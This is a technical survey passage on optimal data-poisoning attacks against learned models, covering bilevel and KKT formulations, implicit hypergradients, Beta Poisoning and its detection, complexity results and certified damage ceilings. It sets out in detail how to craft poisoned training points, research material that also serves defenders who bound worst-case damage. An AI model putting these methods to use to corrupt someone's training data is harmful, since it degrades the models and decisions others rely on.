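Telle, Håvardstun and Hernandez-Orallo (2026), in *Teaching and Learning under Deductive Errors*, consider learners who make mistakes when they check an example against a rule. They measured how often GPT-5-nano, a small language model from OpenAI, wrongly answered whether one number divides another. They then gave it numbers divisible by exactly one of 5, 7, 11, 13 and 17, and asked which one. It chose the wrong divisor less than 10% of the time for numbers on which it had made few checking errors, but often more than half the time for other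 numbers. Measured error rates can thus guide a teacher who has no exact description of the learner. But the model read these numbers in its prompt and did not train on them, so this is at most indirect evidence about poisoning.

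## Replacing training by its optimality conditions

In the small example, the trained model has a formula, w = (4 − x)/(5 + x²), so the attacker can see directly how w changes with x. Most learners have no such formula, and some, such as logistic regression, need an iterative search to find their parameters. The gradient of the training loss is still zero at a smooth minimum, which gives the attacker an equation that the trained parameters must satisfy. If the learner also restricts the parameters, for example by forbidding negative weights, the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions replace this equation. They add a multiplier for each limit, which can be nonzero only when the parameters are exactly at that limit.

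An attacker can either make this equation a constraint, which removes the inner problem, or differentiate it to get the hypergradient.

### One level instead of two

Write G(θ, P) for the gradient of the learner's whole objective, penalty included, with respect to θ. The bilevel program becomes

maximize L(V, θ) over all P in F and all θ

subject to G(θ, P) = 0

The model θ is now a variable that the attacker's solver chooses together with P. For the small example, the program is

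maximize ½(w − 1)² over x and w

subject to 4(w − 1) + x(wx + 1) + w = 0 and −3 ≤ x ≤ 3

The search no longer involves any training. A solver may try x = 3 with w = 0, where the left side of the equation is −1 instead of 0, and then correct w to 0.071. The problem is still difficult because the equation multiplies w by x². This makes the set of permitted pairs curved, so a solver that searches locally can stop at an inferior attack.

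For logistic regression, Moreira Costa and colleagues prove that the single-level program is equivalent to the original, because the ridge penalty leaves only one point where the gradient is zero. They ran a standard local solver from five random starting points on each of eight data sets. All five runs together took less than a second on average, except on Spambase, where they took between 8 and 68 seconds.

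The damage varied widely between data sets. On a data set of genuine and forged banknotes, accuracy fell by 13 percentage points at a poison fraction of 5% and by 29 points at 20%. On breast cancer diagnoses, it fell by 1.4 and 9.9 points at the same fractions. It hardly changed on a data set about the daily direction of the US stock market, but the clean model was right only 51% of the time there, so it had little accuracy to lose.

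### Deriving the implicit gradient

The other approach keeps the two levels and iteratively moves the poisoned points along the hypergradient. To compute the hypergradient, the attacker needs dθ̂/dP, the response of the trained parameters to a small change in the poison. The derivation has four steps.

1. For every P, training returns parameters θ̂ that satisfy G(θ̂, P) = 0.
2. Since G stays at zero as P changes, its total derivative with respect to P is zero. P affects G directly and through θ̂, which gives H · dθ̂/dP + M = 0. Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss with respect to the parameters, and M holds the mixed derivatives, taken once with respect to the parameters and once with respect to the poison.
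3. Solving for the response gives dθ̂/dP = −H⁻¹M.
4. By the chain rule, the hypergradient is −MᵀH⁻¹g, where g is the gradient of the clean loss L(V, θ̂) with respect to the parameters.

The implicit function theorem justifies treating θ̂ as a differentiable function of P if G has continuous derivatives and H is invertible at the trained model. Near the current P, exactly one smooth function θ̂(P) then solves the equation and passes through that model, even if it has no closed form.

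In the small example, G is 4(w − 1) + x(wx + 1) + w. Its derivative with respect to w is 5 + x², and its derivative with respect to x is 2wx + 1. At x = 1, where the trained w is 0.5, these are 6 and 2, so

dw/dx = −2/6 = −1/3

Differentiating the formula for w directly gives (x² − 8x − 5)/(5 + x²)², which is −12/36 at x = 1, the same value as before. Multiplying this value by the gradient of the clean loss gives the hypergradient of 1/6 found earlier.

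The formula uses only the final model, so it does not matter how the learner found that model. *Hard to Forget* (2021), which is about attacks on methods for removing a data point's influence from a trained model, uses the formula for this reason. Its attack can treat the learner's optimizer as a single operation with a known derivative, without differentiating through every iteration.

The attacker then moves the poisoned point slightly, returns it to the feasible set if it has left, retrains, and computes a new gradient. This finds a local optimum that depends on where the attack starts. In the small example, attacks that start to the right of x = −0.58 end at x = 3, with a clean loss of 0.431, while those that start to the left end at x = −3, with a clean loss of only 0.125.

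### Conditions for the formula to hold

The training loss must be smooth enough for G to have a derivative. The LASSO, a linear model whose penalty is the sum of the absolute values of the weights, violates this condition because the penalty has a kink at zero and training sets many weights to exactly zero. A small change in the poison usually leaves such a weight at zero, but a slightly larger change can make it nonzero. *Is feature selection secure against training data poisoning?* (2018) attacks the LASSO with a subgradient, a value chosen from the range of slopes at the kink. The subgradient gives the attacker a direction to try, but it isn't guaranteed to be the right one.

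The Hessian must be invertible. In the earlier example, it was not, because the second word appeared in no training email and so the training loss did not depend on w₂. A small ridge penalty makes the Hessian invertible, but the formula may then be accurate only for tiny changes. With a penalty of 0.001, the formula gives a derivative of about −1,231 for w₂ with respect to s, the amount of the word in the poisoned email. At s = 0.1 this predicts w₂ = −123, while retraining gives −30.

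The zero-gradient equation identifies the trained model only if the training loss has a single point where its gradient is zero. A training loss of w⁴ − 2w² has a zero gradient at −1, 0 and 1, but 0 is a local maximum. If w = 0 were the worst of these models on clean data, the single-level program would return it and overstate the damage, because ordinary training would almost never end there. The implicit gradient is less prone to this error because it is computed at the minimum that training found, but it cannot predict a jump to a different minimum. For convex losses, every point with a zero gradient is a global minimum.

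Finally, training must run to the end. Suppose the learner in the small example starts from the clean model, w = 0.8, and takes a single step of gradient descent with step size 0.1 on data poisoned at x = 1. This gives w = 0.62. The formula evaluated there gives dw/dx = −0.37, which matches neither the true response of this shortened training, −0.26, nor that of complete training, −0.33. Muñoz-González and colleagues point out that numerical training always stops a little short of the optimum, so a loose stopping rule can make the gradient too inaccurate to use. They consider this a main obstacle for neural networks, which take too much computation to train to the required precision.

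### The support vector machine

A support vector machine violates the smoothness condition because its hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y·w·x) for a model without an intercept, has a kink at the margin, where y·w·x = 1, and training often leaves points exactly there. The trained w is a weighted sum of y·x over the training points. Reserve points, which lie beyond the margin, have weight zero, and error points, which fall short of it, have the maximum weight. Margin points, which lie exactly on it, can have any weight in between. The support vectors are the margin points and the error points.

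The small example shows how this affects the derivative. If we keep its data and its penalty of ½w², replace the squared loss with the hinge loss, and allow x to exceed 3, the maximum weight is 1.

| Poisoned feature x | Clean points | Poisoned point | Trained w | dw/dx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | on the margin | short of the margin | 1 | 0 |
| 3 to 4.24 | short of the margin | short of the margin | 4 − x | −1 |
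| above 4.24 | short of the margin | on the margin | −1/x | 1/x² |

Up to x = 3, the poisoned point does no harm. It has weight 1 and contributes −x to w, but the clean points' combined weight of 1 + x cancels this. At x = 3 each clean point reaches the maximum weight, so moving the poisoned point further lowers w. Beyond 4.24 the poisoned point is on the margin and its own weight starts to fall.

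An attack that starts at x = 1 therefore has a gradient of zero and never moves, although a larger x would do harm. The greatest clean loss, 1.24 per clean point, occurs at x = 4.24, where the formula changes. The derivative does not approach zero there, so an attacker who takes steps of fixed length keeps overshooting that point.

To get a usable derivative, Biggio and colleagues require every margin point to stay on the margin as the poisoned point moves. Differentiating this requirement gives a linear system for the changes in the margin points' weights and in the intercept. Mei and Zhu's formula for the support vector machine holds these weights fixed, so at x = 1 in the example it would give the wrong derivative, −1 instead of 0.

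The derivative is valid only while no point moves from one group to another. Biggio and colleagues found it hard to determine how far the poisoned point can move before that happens, so they took many small steps of fixed size. They also warn that the poisoned point can itself become a reserve point. Its weight is then zero, and because that weight multiplies the whole gradient, the gradient is also zero and the attack stops. They reduce this risk by starting from a copy of a clean point with its label flipped, because such a point usually lies well on the wrong side of the boundary.

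In a test with two features and 25 training points per class, the procedure worked despite the kinks. With a linear boundary, it moved the poisoned point to a corner of the permitted region. With a curved boundary, it moved the point to the position that caused the most errors in the area examined. This is encouraging, but with two features the result could be checked by training a classifier for every position of the point on a grid, which is impossible for images.

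### The cost of the Hessian

For a model with p parameters, the Hessian has p² entries, and inverting it takes time proportional to p³. A logistic regression that sorts 28 × 28 pixel images into ten classes has 7,850 parameters, so its Hessian has about 62 million entries and fills half a gigabyte at eight bytes per entry. For a network with a million parameters, small by current standards, the Hessian would fill eight terabytes, and inverting it would take about two million times as long. The attacker also has to repeat the calculation whenever the poison changes. Lu and colleagues conclude that computing a Hessian is infeasible in many realistic settings.

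The order of the multiplications greatly affects the amount of computation. Computing H⁻¹M first means solving a separate linear system for every feature the attacker can change, or 784 systems for one such image. Muñoz-González and colleagues describe how to avoid this by solving Hv = g for a single vector v and then computing −Mᵀv. An iterative solver for this system needs only products of the Hessian with a vector. The attacker can estimate each product from the difference between two training gradients at slightly different parameters, without storing the Hessian's p² entries. Approximating the inverse Hessian saves more time, but the learner still has to train to the optimum.

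### Are linear classifiers too easy for this?

The implicit gradient works best for convex models with few parameters, and an attacker may not need it there. *The Hammer and the Nut* (Cinà, Biggio and colleagues, 2021) argues that bilevel optimization is more than an attacker needs to poison a linear classifier. Its alternative, Beta Poisoning, places wrongly labelled points where one class is densest. A linear classifier cannot isolate these points, so no straight boundary can separate the classes.

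The attacker picks a target class and estimates its density at a point x by averaging exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖²/h) over examples xᵢ of that class, where h is the average distance between pairs of these examples. The attacker then uses gradient ascent to find a point of high density and adds it to the training data under the other class's label. To make the search easier, the attacker builds each poisoned image as a weighted sum of a few real images and optimizes only the weights. Optimizing 15 weights instead of 784 pixel values was enough for the handwritten digits, and 30 instead of 3,072 was enough for the CIFAR-10 photographs. The attacker needs examples similar to the training data, but doesn't need the training data itself or the model's parameters, and doesn't have to retrain the model.

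Cinà and colleagues compared it with bilevel attacks on support vector machines and logistic regressions that distinguish two kinds of image. They used 400 clean training images for the digits and 300 for the photographs, with poison fractions of up to 25%. Beta Poisoning lowered test accuracy about as much as the bilevel attacks did, and sometimes more when the model had a weak penalty. It was also much faster. These are the times needed to generate the largest attacks:

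| Data and model | Bilevel attack | Beta Poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, support vector machine | 123–168 s | 11 s |
| Digits, logistic regression | 261–460 s | 11 s |
| Photographs, support vector machine | 40–116 s | 6–7 s |
| Photographs, logistic regression | 6,386–17,789 s | 7–9 s |

This is a strong case against using the slower bilevel attack on a linear model. But the gap of up to five hours is partly due to how that attack worked. Moreira Costa and colleagues' solver took about ten seconds to place some 276 poisoned emails among 1,380 clean ones, although each email had only 57 features.

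An attack that matches a bilevel attack may also fall short of the worst case, because the bilevel attacks in the comparison were themselves local searches. Cinà and colleagues acknowledge that their poisoning points lie far from the best solution of the bilevel program. In the original small example, with squared loss, Beta Poisoning would put the point at x = 1, where all the clean points are. This would give a clean loss of 0.125, less than a third of the 0.431 at the true optimum.

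Beta Poisoning and the implicit gradient are both approximate attacks, so each gives only a lower bound on the possible damage. The single-level program can also give an upper bound, because a global solver can bound the optimum from above even when it cannot find the optimum itself. That upper bound is a good reason to keep the bilevel formulation for linear models, but it does not show that the implicit gradient is a better attack than Beta Poisoning.

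In *Beta poisoning attacks against machine learning models*, Gürsoy, Kara and Köprücü (2022) found that Beta Poisoning was ineffective against neural networks, which can bend their decision boundaries around the poisoned points. They also trained a detector that identified poisoned points with 99% accuracy on the digits and 93% on the photographs.

The poisoned points are easy to detect because they lie close together near the average of the target class. Gulciftci and Gursoy (2025), in *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models*, built four filters on this observation. One flags points that are unusually close to their nearest neighbours, and another flags those too close to the average of the class they are not labelled as. With a fifth of the data poisoned, both filters flagged every poisoned image and no clean ones in both the digits and the photographs. A third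 filter, which compares the labels of nearer and more distant neighbours, also found every poisoned image in the digits, but 45% of the images it flagged were clean.

Gulciftci and Gursoy got the perfect scores with distance thresholds they chose to maximize accuracy in these same experiments. A real defender would have to set the thresholds without knowing which points are poisoned. The attacker also did not try to evade the filters, and Gulciftci and Gursoy leave evasion for future work. In either Beta Poisoning or the bilevel program, an attacker who knew the threshold could restrict the feasible set to points at least a minimum distance from the class average. Only the bilevel program would then choose among the remaining points by how much they damage the trained model.

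## How hard the exact problem is

An attacker who follows the hypergradient can get stuck at an inferior attack even when choosing only one number. In the small example, the search can end at x = −3, with a clean loss of 0.125, instead of x = 3, with 0.431. Every small permitted change from x = −3 makes the attack worse, so the gradient there does not point towards the better attack at x = 3.

The number of local optima grows with the number of poisoned points. With two points, both labelled −1, the trained model is w = (4 − x₁ − x₂)/(5 + x₁² + x₂²), and all four corners of the permitted square are local optima. The clean loss is 0.591 with both points at 3, 0.341 with one at 3 and the other at −3, and 0.160 with both at −3.

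An attacker with one or two numbers to choose can try a fine grid of values. The largest Spambase attack by Moreira Costa and colleagues requires choosing 15,732 numbers, and even two candidate values for each would give 2 to the power of 15,732 combinations. Trying only the corners can also miss the best attack. With ten poisoned points in the small example, the best corner puts all of them at x = 3 and gives a clean loss of 0.811, while putting all ten at x = 1.21 gives 0.997.

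### What NP and Σ2p mean

Complexity classes describe how the time needed to solve a problem grows with its size. They apply to yes-or-no questions, such as "Is there an attack that raises the clean loss to at least 0.4?" An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length.

A yes-or-no problem belongs to NP if every "yes" answer has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. For the question above, x = 3 is such a proof, because anyone can train on it and measure the loss. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. Most researchers believe that no NP-hard problem has a polynomial-time algorithm.

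The class Σ2p (read "sigma two p") covers questions of the form "Is there a choice such that, for every response, something holds?" For example, given one coin each of value 1, 2 and 5, is there an amount from 1 to 8 that cannot be paid exactly? The answer is yes, because no selection of coins adds up to 4. Confirming this means ruling out every selection, and the number of selections doubles with each new coin. Besançon, Anjos and Brotcorne (2020), in *Complexity of near-optimal robust versions of multilevel optimization problems*, explain the class with an oracle, an imaginary device that answers any NP question instantly. A computer with this oracle could check a proposed answer to a Σ2p question in polynomial time.

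Poisoning seems to have this form too. The attacker asks whether there are poisoned points and a model such that the model does badly on clean data and no other model has a lower training loss.

### Do the general results apply to poisoning?

The known results for bilevel programs in general are discouraging. In *Geometric and computational hardness of bilevel programming*, Bolte, Lê and colleagues (2025) prove that the leader's objective can be almost any function, including one with jumps, even if the functions at both levels are infinitely differentiable. They also prove that deciding whether the best value lies below a given number is Σ2p-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in Σ2p, for programs built from polynomials of degree five or less in which each of the follower's variables has a fixed range. Their hardness proof translates a general version of the coin problem into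 a bilevel program.

The trained model can jump even when the loss is smooth. Suppose a learner picks w between 0 and 1 to minimize −xw. It returns 0 for every negative x and 1 for every positive x, so the trained model jumps at x = 0. Adding a penalty of ½λw² to the loss changes the solution to w = x/λ, cut off at 0 and 1. The jump becomes a ramp of width λ, which is still very steep if λ is small.

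The penalty makes the training loss strongly convex, meaning it curves upward by at least a fixed amount in every direction. A ridge penalty does this for any convex loss. Training then produces a single model, which changes smoothly with the data if the loss is smooth and the parameters are unconstrained. Bolte and colleagues call this a very favourable situation. They show that convexity alone does not guarantee such smoothness, because a convex inner problem can still give the leader an objective with any number of jumps.

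Strong convexity also makes Σ2p-hardness unlikely. Besançon and colleagues explain that bilevel problems are generally Σ2p-hard when the inner problem has no polynomial-time solution. Ridge regression and logistic regression are quick to train to any practical precision, so the attacker can check a proposed attack with a single training run. Apart from rounding, the attacker's question is therefore in NP. The same argument applies to a neural network if the follower is a fixed training procedure instead of an exact minimizer, because the attacker can then check an attack by running that procedure.

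A problem in NP can still be very hard. The two-point example has a ridge penalty, and its outer problem has four local optima. Linear bilevel programs, in which every objective and constraint is linear, are NP-complete. *On the Computational Complexity of Bilevel Integer Linear Programming* (Sugishita and Carvalho, 2026) reports that this is true even if the leader controls only one variable. It also proves that the problem is Σ2p-complete when all variables are whole numbers, which had been an open question for 40 years.

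These theorems do not show that poisoning ridge or logistic regression is NP-hard. In a linear bilevel program, the follower's solution can jump from one corner of its permitted region to another, and strong convexity rules that out. An easy case listed by Sugishita and Carvalho is a more useful comparison. A linear bilevel program can be solved in polynomial time if the number of follower variables is fixed, and in poisoning those variables are the model's parameters.

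The small example is easy in the same way because it has only one parameter. For a given w, a poisoned point at x adds x(wx + 1) to the derivative of the training loss, while the clean points and the penalty contribute 5w − 4. As x runs from −3 to 3, the poisoned point's contribution covers an interval, and ten points can produce any total in ten times that interval. The attacker can therefore scan the values of w and keep the worst one for which the poison can cancel 5w − 4. This gives the attack at x = 1.21, and the scan would take no longer with a thousand poisoned points. But each extra parameter adds a dimension to the scan, which becomes infeasible at far fewer than the 58 parameters of the Spambase filter.

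### Greedy attacks with a guarantee

Some NP-hard attack problems have fast approximate solutions. In *Some Submodular Data-Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learners*, Mei and Zhu (2015) studied attacks with a submodular payoff, meaning that the gain from adding an item never increases as more items are selected. A greedy algorithm keeps adding the item with the largest gain per unit of cost until the budget runs out. The better of this selection and the best single item achieves at least 1 − 1/√e, or about 39%, of the best possible payoff.

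In Mei and Zhu's first attack, the attacker flips labels to steer a classifier toward a target model, and each flip uses its own amount of the attacker's budget. They score a flip by how much it lowers the target model's training loss. Choosing the flips with the highest total score within the budget is the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard only because the flips use different amounts. If they all used the same amount, the attacker would take the flips with the highest scores.

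However, the score does not account for training. A set of flips can give the target model a low loss while another model has a lower one, and Mei and Zhu acknowledge that the learner may not arrive at the target. The 39% guarantee therefore applies only to the score, not to the effect on the trained model.

In the test, the attacker wanted to reverse the sign of one weight in classifiers trained on 699 breast cancer records. Each label flip had a random cost between 1 and 10. The budget was 700, while flipping every label would have cost about 3,800. The greedy attack moved the weight toward its target much faster than random flips did, and no other weight changed by more than 0.2. Random flips are a weak baseline, but the result suggests the score is a useful guide.

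The guarantee does cover the real payoff in their attack on a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training point and so has no parameters to train. The attacker picks points from a pool and labels them all positive. Each one makes the classifier mislabel the negative inputs that are closer to it than to any clean point. An input affected by more than one of these points counts only once, which makes the payoff submodular.

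Mei and Zhu tested this on a classifier that tells the handwritten digits 1 and 7 apart. The attack added 40 images of sevens labelled as ones, less than 1% of the training set, and changed the predictions for about 4% of the validation images. Adding 40 negative hotel reviews labelled as positive, about 2% of the training set, changed about 14% of predictions. The chosen sevens were spread widely. A mislabelled seven has few nearby images to affect if it is isolated, and too many correctly labelled sevens counteract it if it is in a dense region.

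An exact solution is sometimes possible when there is only one poisoned point. Li, Lai and Cui (2021), in *Optimal Feature Manipulation Attacks Against Linear Regression*, give a formula for the point that best changes one chosen coefficient, subject to a limit on the point's size. *The Price of Tailoring the Index to Your Data* (2020) presents an attack on database indexes that use regression to predict where a record is stored. The attack finds the best single poisoned key in one pass over the data.

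### Exact programs for linear models

For attacks with many points, researchers have replaced training with its optimality conditions and given the resulting single-level program to general-purpose solvers. *Design of Poisoning Attacks on Linear Regression Using Bilevel Optimization* (Şuvak, Anjos and colleagues, 2021) does this for linear regression, choosing the poisoned points either all at once or a few at a time. Its attacks beat an earlier benchmark on two data sets. The program is exact, but the solver searched only for local optima.

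In *Generating Poisoning Attacks against Ridge Regression Models with Categorical Features*, Guedes-Ayala, Schewe and colleagues (2025) looked for global solutions and also let the attacker choose categories, such as a house's neighbourhood. The data represent each neighbourhood as a column of zeros and ones, with exactly one 1 per house. Earlier attacks treated these entries as ordinary numbers and rounded them, or left them fixed.

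Gurobi, a commercial solver, found a solution and proved it optimal only with one poisoned point and at most two features of each kind. With up to three points, it did no better than a local search over the numerical features alone. On data sets of the size used in earlier studies, it made no progress beyond its first relaxation.

The proofs of optimality for the tiny cases also depend on a limit on the learner's weights, and the derivation of that limit has a gap. It assumes that s/(s² + λ) falls as s grows, which is true only when s is above √λ. Here s is a singular value of the data, which measures how far the data extend in one direction. For a model with a single feature that is zero in all the clean data, the limit is zero, yet one poisoned point can make the weight nonzero. Since s/(s² + λ) never exceeds 1/(2√λ), the derivation could safely use that value instead.

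For problems of realistic size, Guedes-Ayala and colleagues use a heuristic. It improves the numerical features batch by batch with a local solver. It then gives each poisoned point the categories with either the highest or the lowest weights, whichever makes the prediction worse, and refits the model. Before any change to the categories, their way of handling the batches already raised the error on house prices by 1.7% to 7.8% over the method of Şuvak and colleagues, so the earlier attacks were not optimal. On health care data with only three numerical features, the increase was below 1%.

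### Bounding the damage from above

A global solver computes two bounds on the maximum damage an attacker can do. The primal bound is the damage done by the best attack found so far, and the dual bound is a proven ceiling that no permitted attack can exceed. If the two bounds are equal, the attack is optimal.

In the small example, a short calculation gives a ceiling on what an attack can achieve. For x between −3 and 3, 4 − x is at least 1 and 5 + x² is at most 14, so w = (4 − x)/(5 + x²) is never below 1/14, or about 0.071. The attack at x = 3 reaches exactly 1/14, so it is the best possible attack in this range.

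There is usually a gap between the bounds at first. If x may go up to 5, the best attack is x = 5, with a clean loss of 0.534. Over this range, 4 − x can be as low as −1 and 5 + x² as low as 5, which shows only that w is at least −0.2 and the loss at most 0.72, 35% above the attack's loss. These two extremes occur at different values of x, so splitting the range tightens the bound. For x up to 4, w is never negative and the loss is at most 0.5, less than the attack achieves, so the solver can discard that part. Between 4 and 5, the loss is at most 0.549, only 3% above the attack's loss. This method of splitting and discarding is called branch and bound.

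It works best when few parts of the problem are nonconvex. The single-level program for logistic regression contains the sigmoid, an S-shaped function, and products of the unknown features and the unknown coefficients. Moreira Costa and colleagues rewrite this program in three steps.

1. Let z be the model's score in favour of a point's wrong label, so that the point's loss is φ(z) = log(1 + eᶻ). How strongly the point pulls on the coefficients is given by the sigmoid of z, which is also the probability the model assigns to the wrong label. A new variable α, between 0 and 1, stands for this pull.
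2. Define φ*(α) = α log α + (1 − α) log(1 − α). The gap φ(z) + φ*(α) − αz is never negative, and it is zero only when α equals the sigmoid of z. Requiring all the gaps to add up to at most zero therefore forces each α to the right value. At the trained model, the products αz add up to minus twice the ridge penalty. Substituting this removes the products and leaves a convex constraint.
3. For each poisoned point, replace the features x by h = αx. The condition that the gradient is zero then becomes linear.

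The clean loss also becomes a concave function, which is easy to maximize. The only remaining nonconvex constraints are equations that link αz for each poisoned point to products of h and the coefficients. SCIP, an open-source solver, encloses each product in the smallest convex region that its factors' ranges allow, then splits the ranges.

Moreira Costa and colleagues ran this global search on their eight data sets at four poison fractions. The table shows the results alongside the accuracy drops from their local solver, which are averaged over five random splits of the data. Each loss is the total over the clean training data in one split after an hour of global search, using either the new formulation or the direct one.

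| Data set | Accuracy drop at 5% poison (points) | Accuracy drop at 20% poison (points) | Loss from best attack, 5% | Proven ceiling, 5% | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 1.4 | 9.9 | 45.6 | 73.8 | 62% |
| Stock market | 1.2 | 0.3 | 262.0 | 272.9 | 4% |
| Glass fragments | 1.5 | 17.1 | 33.4 | 36.4 | 9% |
| Colleges | 14.4 | 18.5 | 102.5 | 126.1 | 23% |
| Orange juice brands | 3.5 | 9.3 | 150.4 | 180.4 | 20% |
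| Banknotes | 13.2 | 28.7 | 210.0 | 248.6 | 18% |
| Radar signals | 2.7 | 9.9 | 52.9 | 62.5 | 18% |
| Spambase | 26.0 | 26.7 | 913.0 | 967.4 | 6% |

None of the 128 runs, which covered two versions of each formulation, proved an attack optimal. The smallest case required choosing only 27 numbers, nine measurements for each of three poisoned glass fragments. At a poison fraction of 20%, the gap was wider on all eight data sets.

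A gap can be small even without a successful search. A model with all coefficients at zero gives both labels a probability of one half and has a loss of log 2, or 0.693, on every point. Training cannot end with a higher total loss, so the clean loss cannot exceed 0.693 times the number of clean and poisoned points. On the stock market data, the clean model is already close to guessing, and this bound alone gives a gap of 4%. In an hour, the direct formulation never improved on the bound, but the new one always did, typically reducing the gap by a factor of 1.6.

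The remaining gaps probably come more from loose upper bounds than from weak attacks. Different formulations usually reached almost the same loss, although they could all have missed the same better attack. The ranges the researchers could prove for the poisoned points' variables also stayed very wide, and in every case α could still be almost anything from 0 to 1.

### What a ceiling offers a defender

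A ceiling on the loss also covers attacks that nobody has thought of yet. On the banknote data, the best attack found with 21 poisoned points raises the average loss on the 412 clean training notes to 0.51. Up to small numerical errors, no choice of features for those points can raise it above 0.60. A learner could compute this ceiling for several ridge penalties and prefer a penalty that gives a low ceiling, because one that only resists known attacks may fail against a new attack.

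But the attacker in this model cannot choose the labels, which alternate between the two classes. An attacker who gave every poisoned note the same label could push the loss above the ceiling. The ceiling also applies to the loss on the training data, which is a poor guide to accuracy. Each misclassified note has a loss of at least 0.693, so a total loss of 248.6 still allows 358 of the 412 notes to be misclassified. The defender can therefore rule out an average loss above 0.60 but not an error rate of 87%. By comparison, the attacks found at this budget lowered test accuracy by 13 points.

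## Approximations that scale to neural networks

Exact programs fail on models much smaller than a neural network. Against a network, an attacker has to improve the poison step by step along the hypergradient, −MᵀH⁻¹g, where g is the gradient of the clean loss. Inverting the Hessian, H, takes the most computation.

### Solving for one vector

As before, the attacker can avoid the inverse by solving Hv = g for one vector v, using only products of H with other vectors. These products can be computed exactly, because for a fixed vector u, the dot product of the training gradient with u is a single number, and its derivative with respect to the parameters is Hu. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) uses the fact that computing Hu for one training example takes about as long as computing that example's gradient.

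Conjugate gradient, a standard solver, solves Hv = g by minimizing ½vᵀHv − gᵀv, whose gradient, Hv − g, is zero at the solution. It chooses each search direction so that later steps do not undo earlier ones. An exact answer can take as many steps as there are parameters, but a few steps often come close. The minimum exists only if the training loss curves upward in every direction, which is often not the case in a network that has not finished training. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) points out that conjugate gradient also tends to struggle when each step estimates H from a different random batch of examples.

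The Neumann series tolerates such noise better. It extends the formula for a geometric series to matrices:

H⁻¹g = α[g + (I − αH)g + (I − αH)²g + …]

I is the identity matrix and α is a step size. In the small example with the poisoned point at x = 1, H is 6 and the exact hypergradient is 0.167. With α = 0.1, one term of the series gives 0.1, two give 0.14 and three give 0.156. With α = 1, each term is −5 times the one before, and the sum diverges.

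In *Optimizing Millions of Hyperparameters by Implicit Differentiation*, Lorraine, Vicol and Duvenaud (2019) prove that cutting the series off after *k* terms is equivalent to differentiating through *k* steps of gradient descent that start from the trained model. However, the series needs the same amount of memory for any *k*, because it reuses the final parameters instead of storing every step.

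A short series is inaccurate in directions where the loss is nearly flat. In the earlier example, no training email contained a particular word, so the curvature in that word's weight was only the 0.001 that came from the penalty. The exact inverse multiplies that component of g by 1,000, but ten terms of the series with α = 0.1 multiply it by about 1. A little poison can also move the model furthest in these nearly flat directions. Wang and colleagues found that these directions are essential for predicting the effects of training data, and the series can take thousands of terms to capture them.

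The approximation that takes the least computation replaces H with the identity matrix, so v equals g. Lorraine and colleagues compared it with the series on a related problem, tuning a network that alters the training images of a CIFAR-10 classifier. Test accuracy was 92.6% without tuning, 94.1% with the identity and 94.6% with three Neumann terms. The identity therefore achieved three quarters of the gain without using curvature information. Conjugate gradient was unstable on this problem and did no better than the identity.

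### Kronecker-factored curvature

Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (KFAC) replaces the Hessian with a matrix that is easy to invert directly. It ignores interactions between layers and approximates each layer's curvature separately. Let a be a layer's input for a training example, and let b be the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. KFAC averages aaᵀ over the examples to get A, and bbᵀ to get B. It approximates the layer's curvature by the Kronecker product of B and A, which contains every entry of B multiplied by every entry of A.

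To apply the inverse, the attacker arranges the layer's part of g as a matrix V with the same shape as the weights and computes B⁻¹VA⁻¹. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the full curvature matrix has a trillion entries, while A and B together have two million. This saving requires a further approximation, because KFAC multiplies two averages where the exact calculation would average the products. Users also add a small constant, called damping, to the diagonals of A and B to keep them invertible.

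*Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients* (Liao, Dangel and Yu, 2026) measured the error of each approximate inverse on random linear regressions with 100 data points. With 500 parameters, the relative error was 0.8% for KFAC, 8% for ten steps of conjugate gradient, 14% for fifty Neumann terms and 49% for the identity matrix. This test favours KFAC because, apart from sampling error and damping, KFAC is exact for linear models with squared loss. With ten parameters, conjugate gradient was more accurate than KFAC.

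### Influence functions

The same inverse gives a quick estimate of what one more training point would do. Suppose the learner adds a point z to the training loss with weight ε. An influence function is the derivative of the trained parameters with respect to that weight, at ε = 0:

dθ̂/dε = −H⁻¹ · (gradient of the loss on z)

Increasing ε from 0 to 1 adds the point in full, so the estimate of the new parameters is the old parameters plus this derivative. An attacker can use this estimate to compare many candidate points without retraining the model. It also handles large or discrete changes, such as a flipped label.

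In the small example, the clean model has w = 0.8 and a Hessian of 5. At that weight, the gradient of the loss on a poisoned point is x(0.8x + 1), so the predicted weight is 0.8 − x(0.8x + 1)/5.

| Poisoned feature x | Predicted w | Trained w | Hessian with the point added |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | −0.04 | 0.5 | 14 |
| −1 | 0.84 | 0.833 | 6 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.5 | 6 |
| 3 | −1.24 | 0.071 | 14 |

The estimate is good near the clean data but very bad at x = 3. It divides by the old Hessian, but the new point adds x² to the curvature, which makes the loss steeper on both sides of its minimum and keeps w from moving as far. Dividing by the new Hessian gives 0.8 − 10.2/14 = 0.071, which is exact for squared loss.

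A point's leverage, h, is the share of the curvature that comes from that point. Here h = x²/(5 + x²), which is 17% at x = 1 and 64% at x = 3. The influence function overstates the effect of adding the point by a factor of 1/(1 − h), which is 1.2 at x = 1 and 2.8 at x = 3. Poison points often have high leverage, because the most harmful points tend to lie at the edge of the feasible set.

Koh and Liang's estimate of the change in the clean loss adds a second approximation by multiplying the predicted change in w by the slope of the clean loss at the old model. At x = 3, the predicted loss is 0.428, very close to the true 0.431, but only because the errors from the two approximations cancel. At x = 8.6, the predicted loss is 2.73, while the true loss is 0.56.

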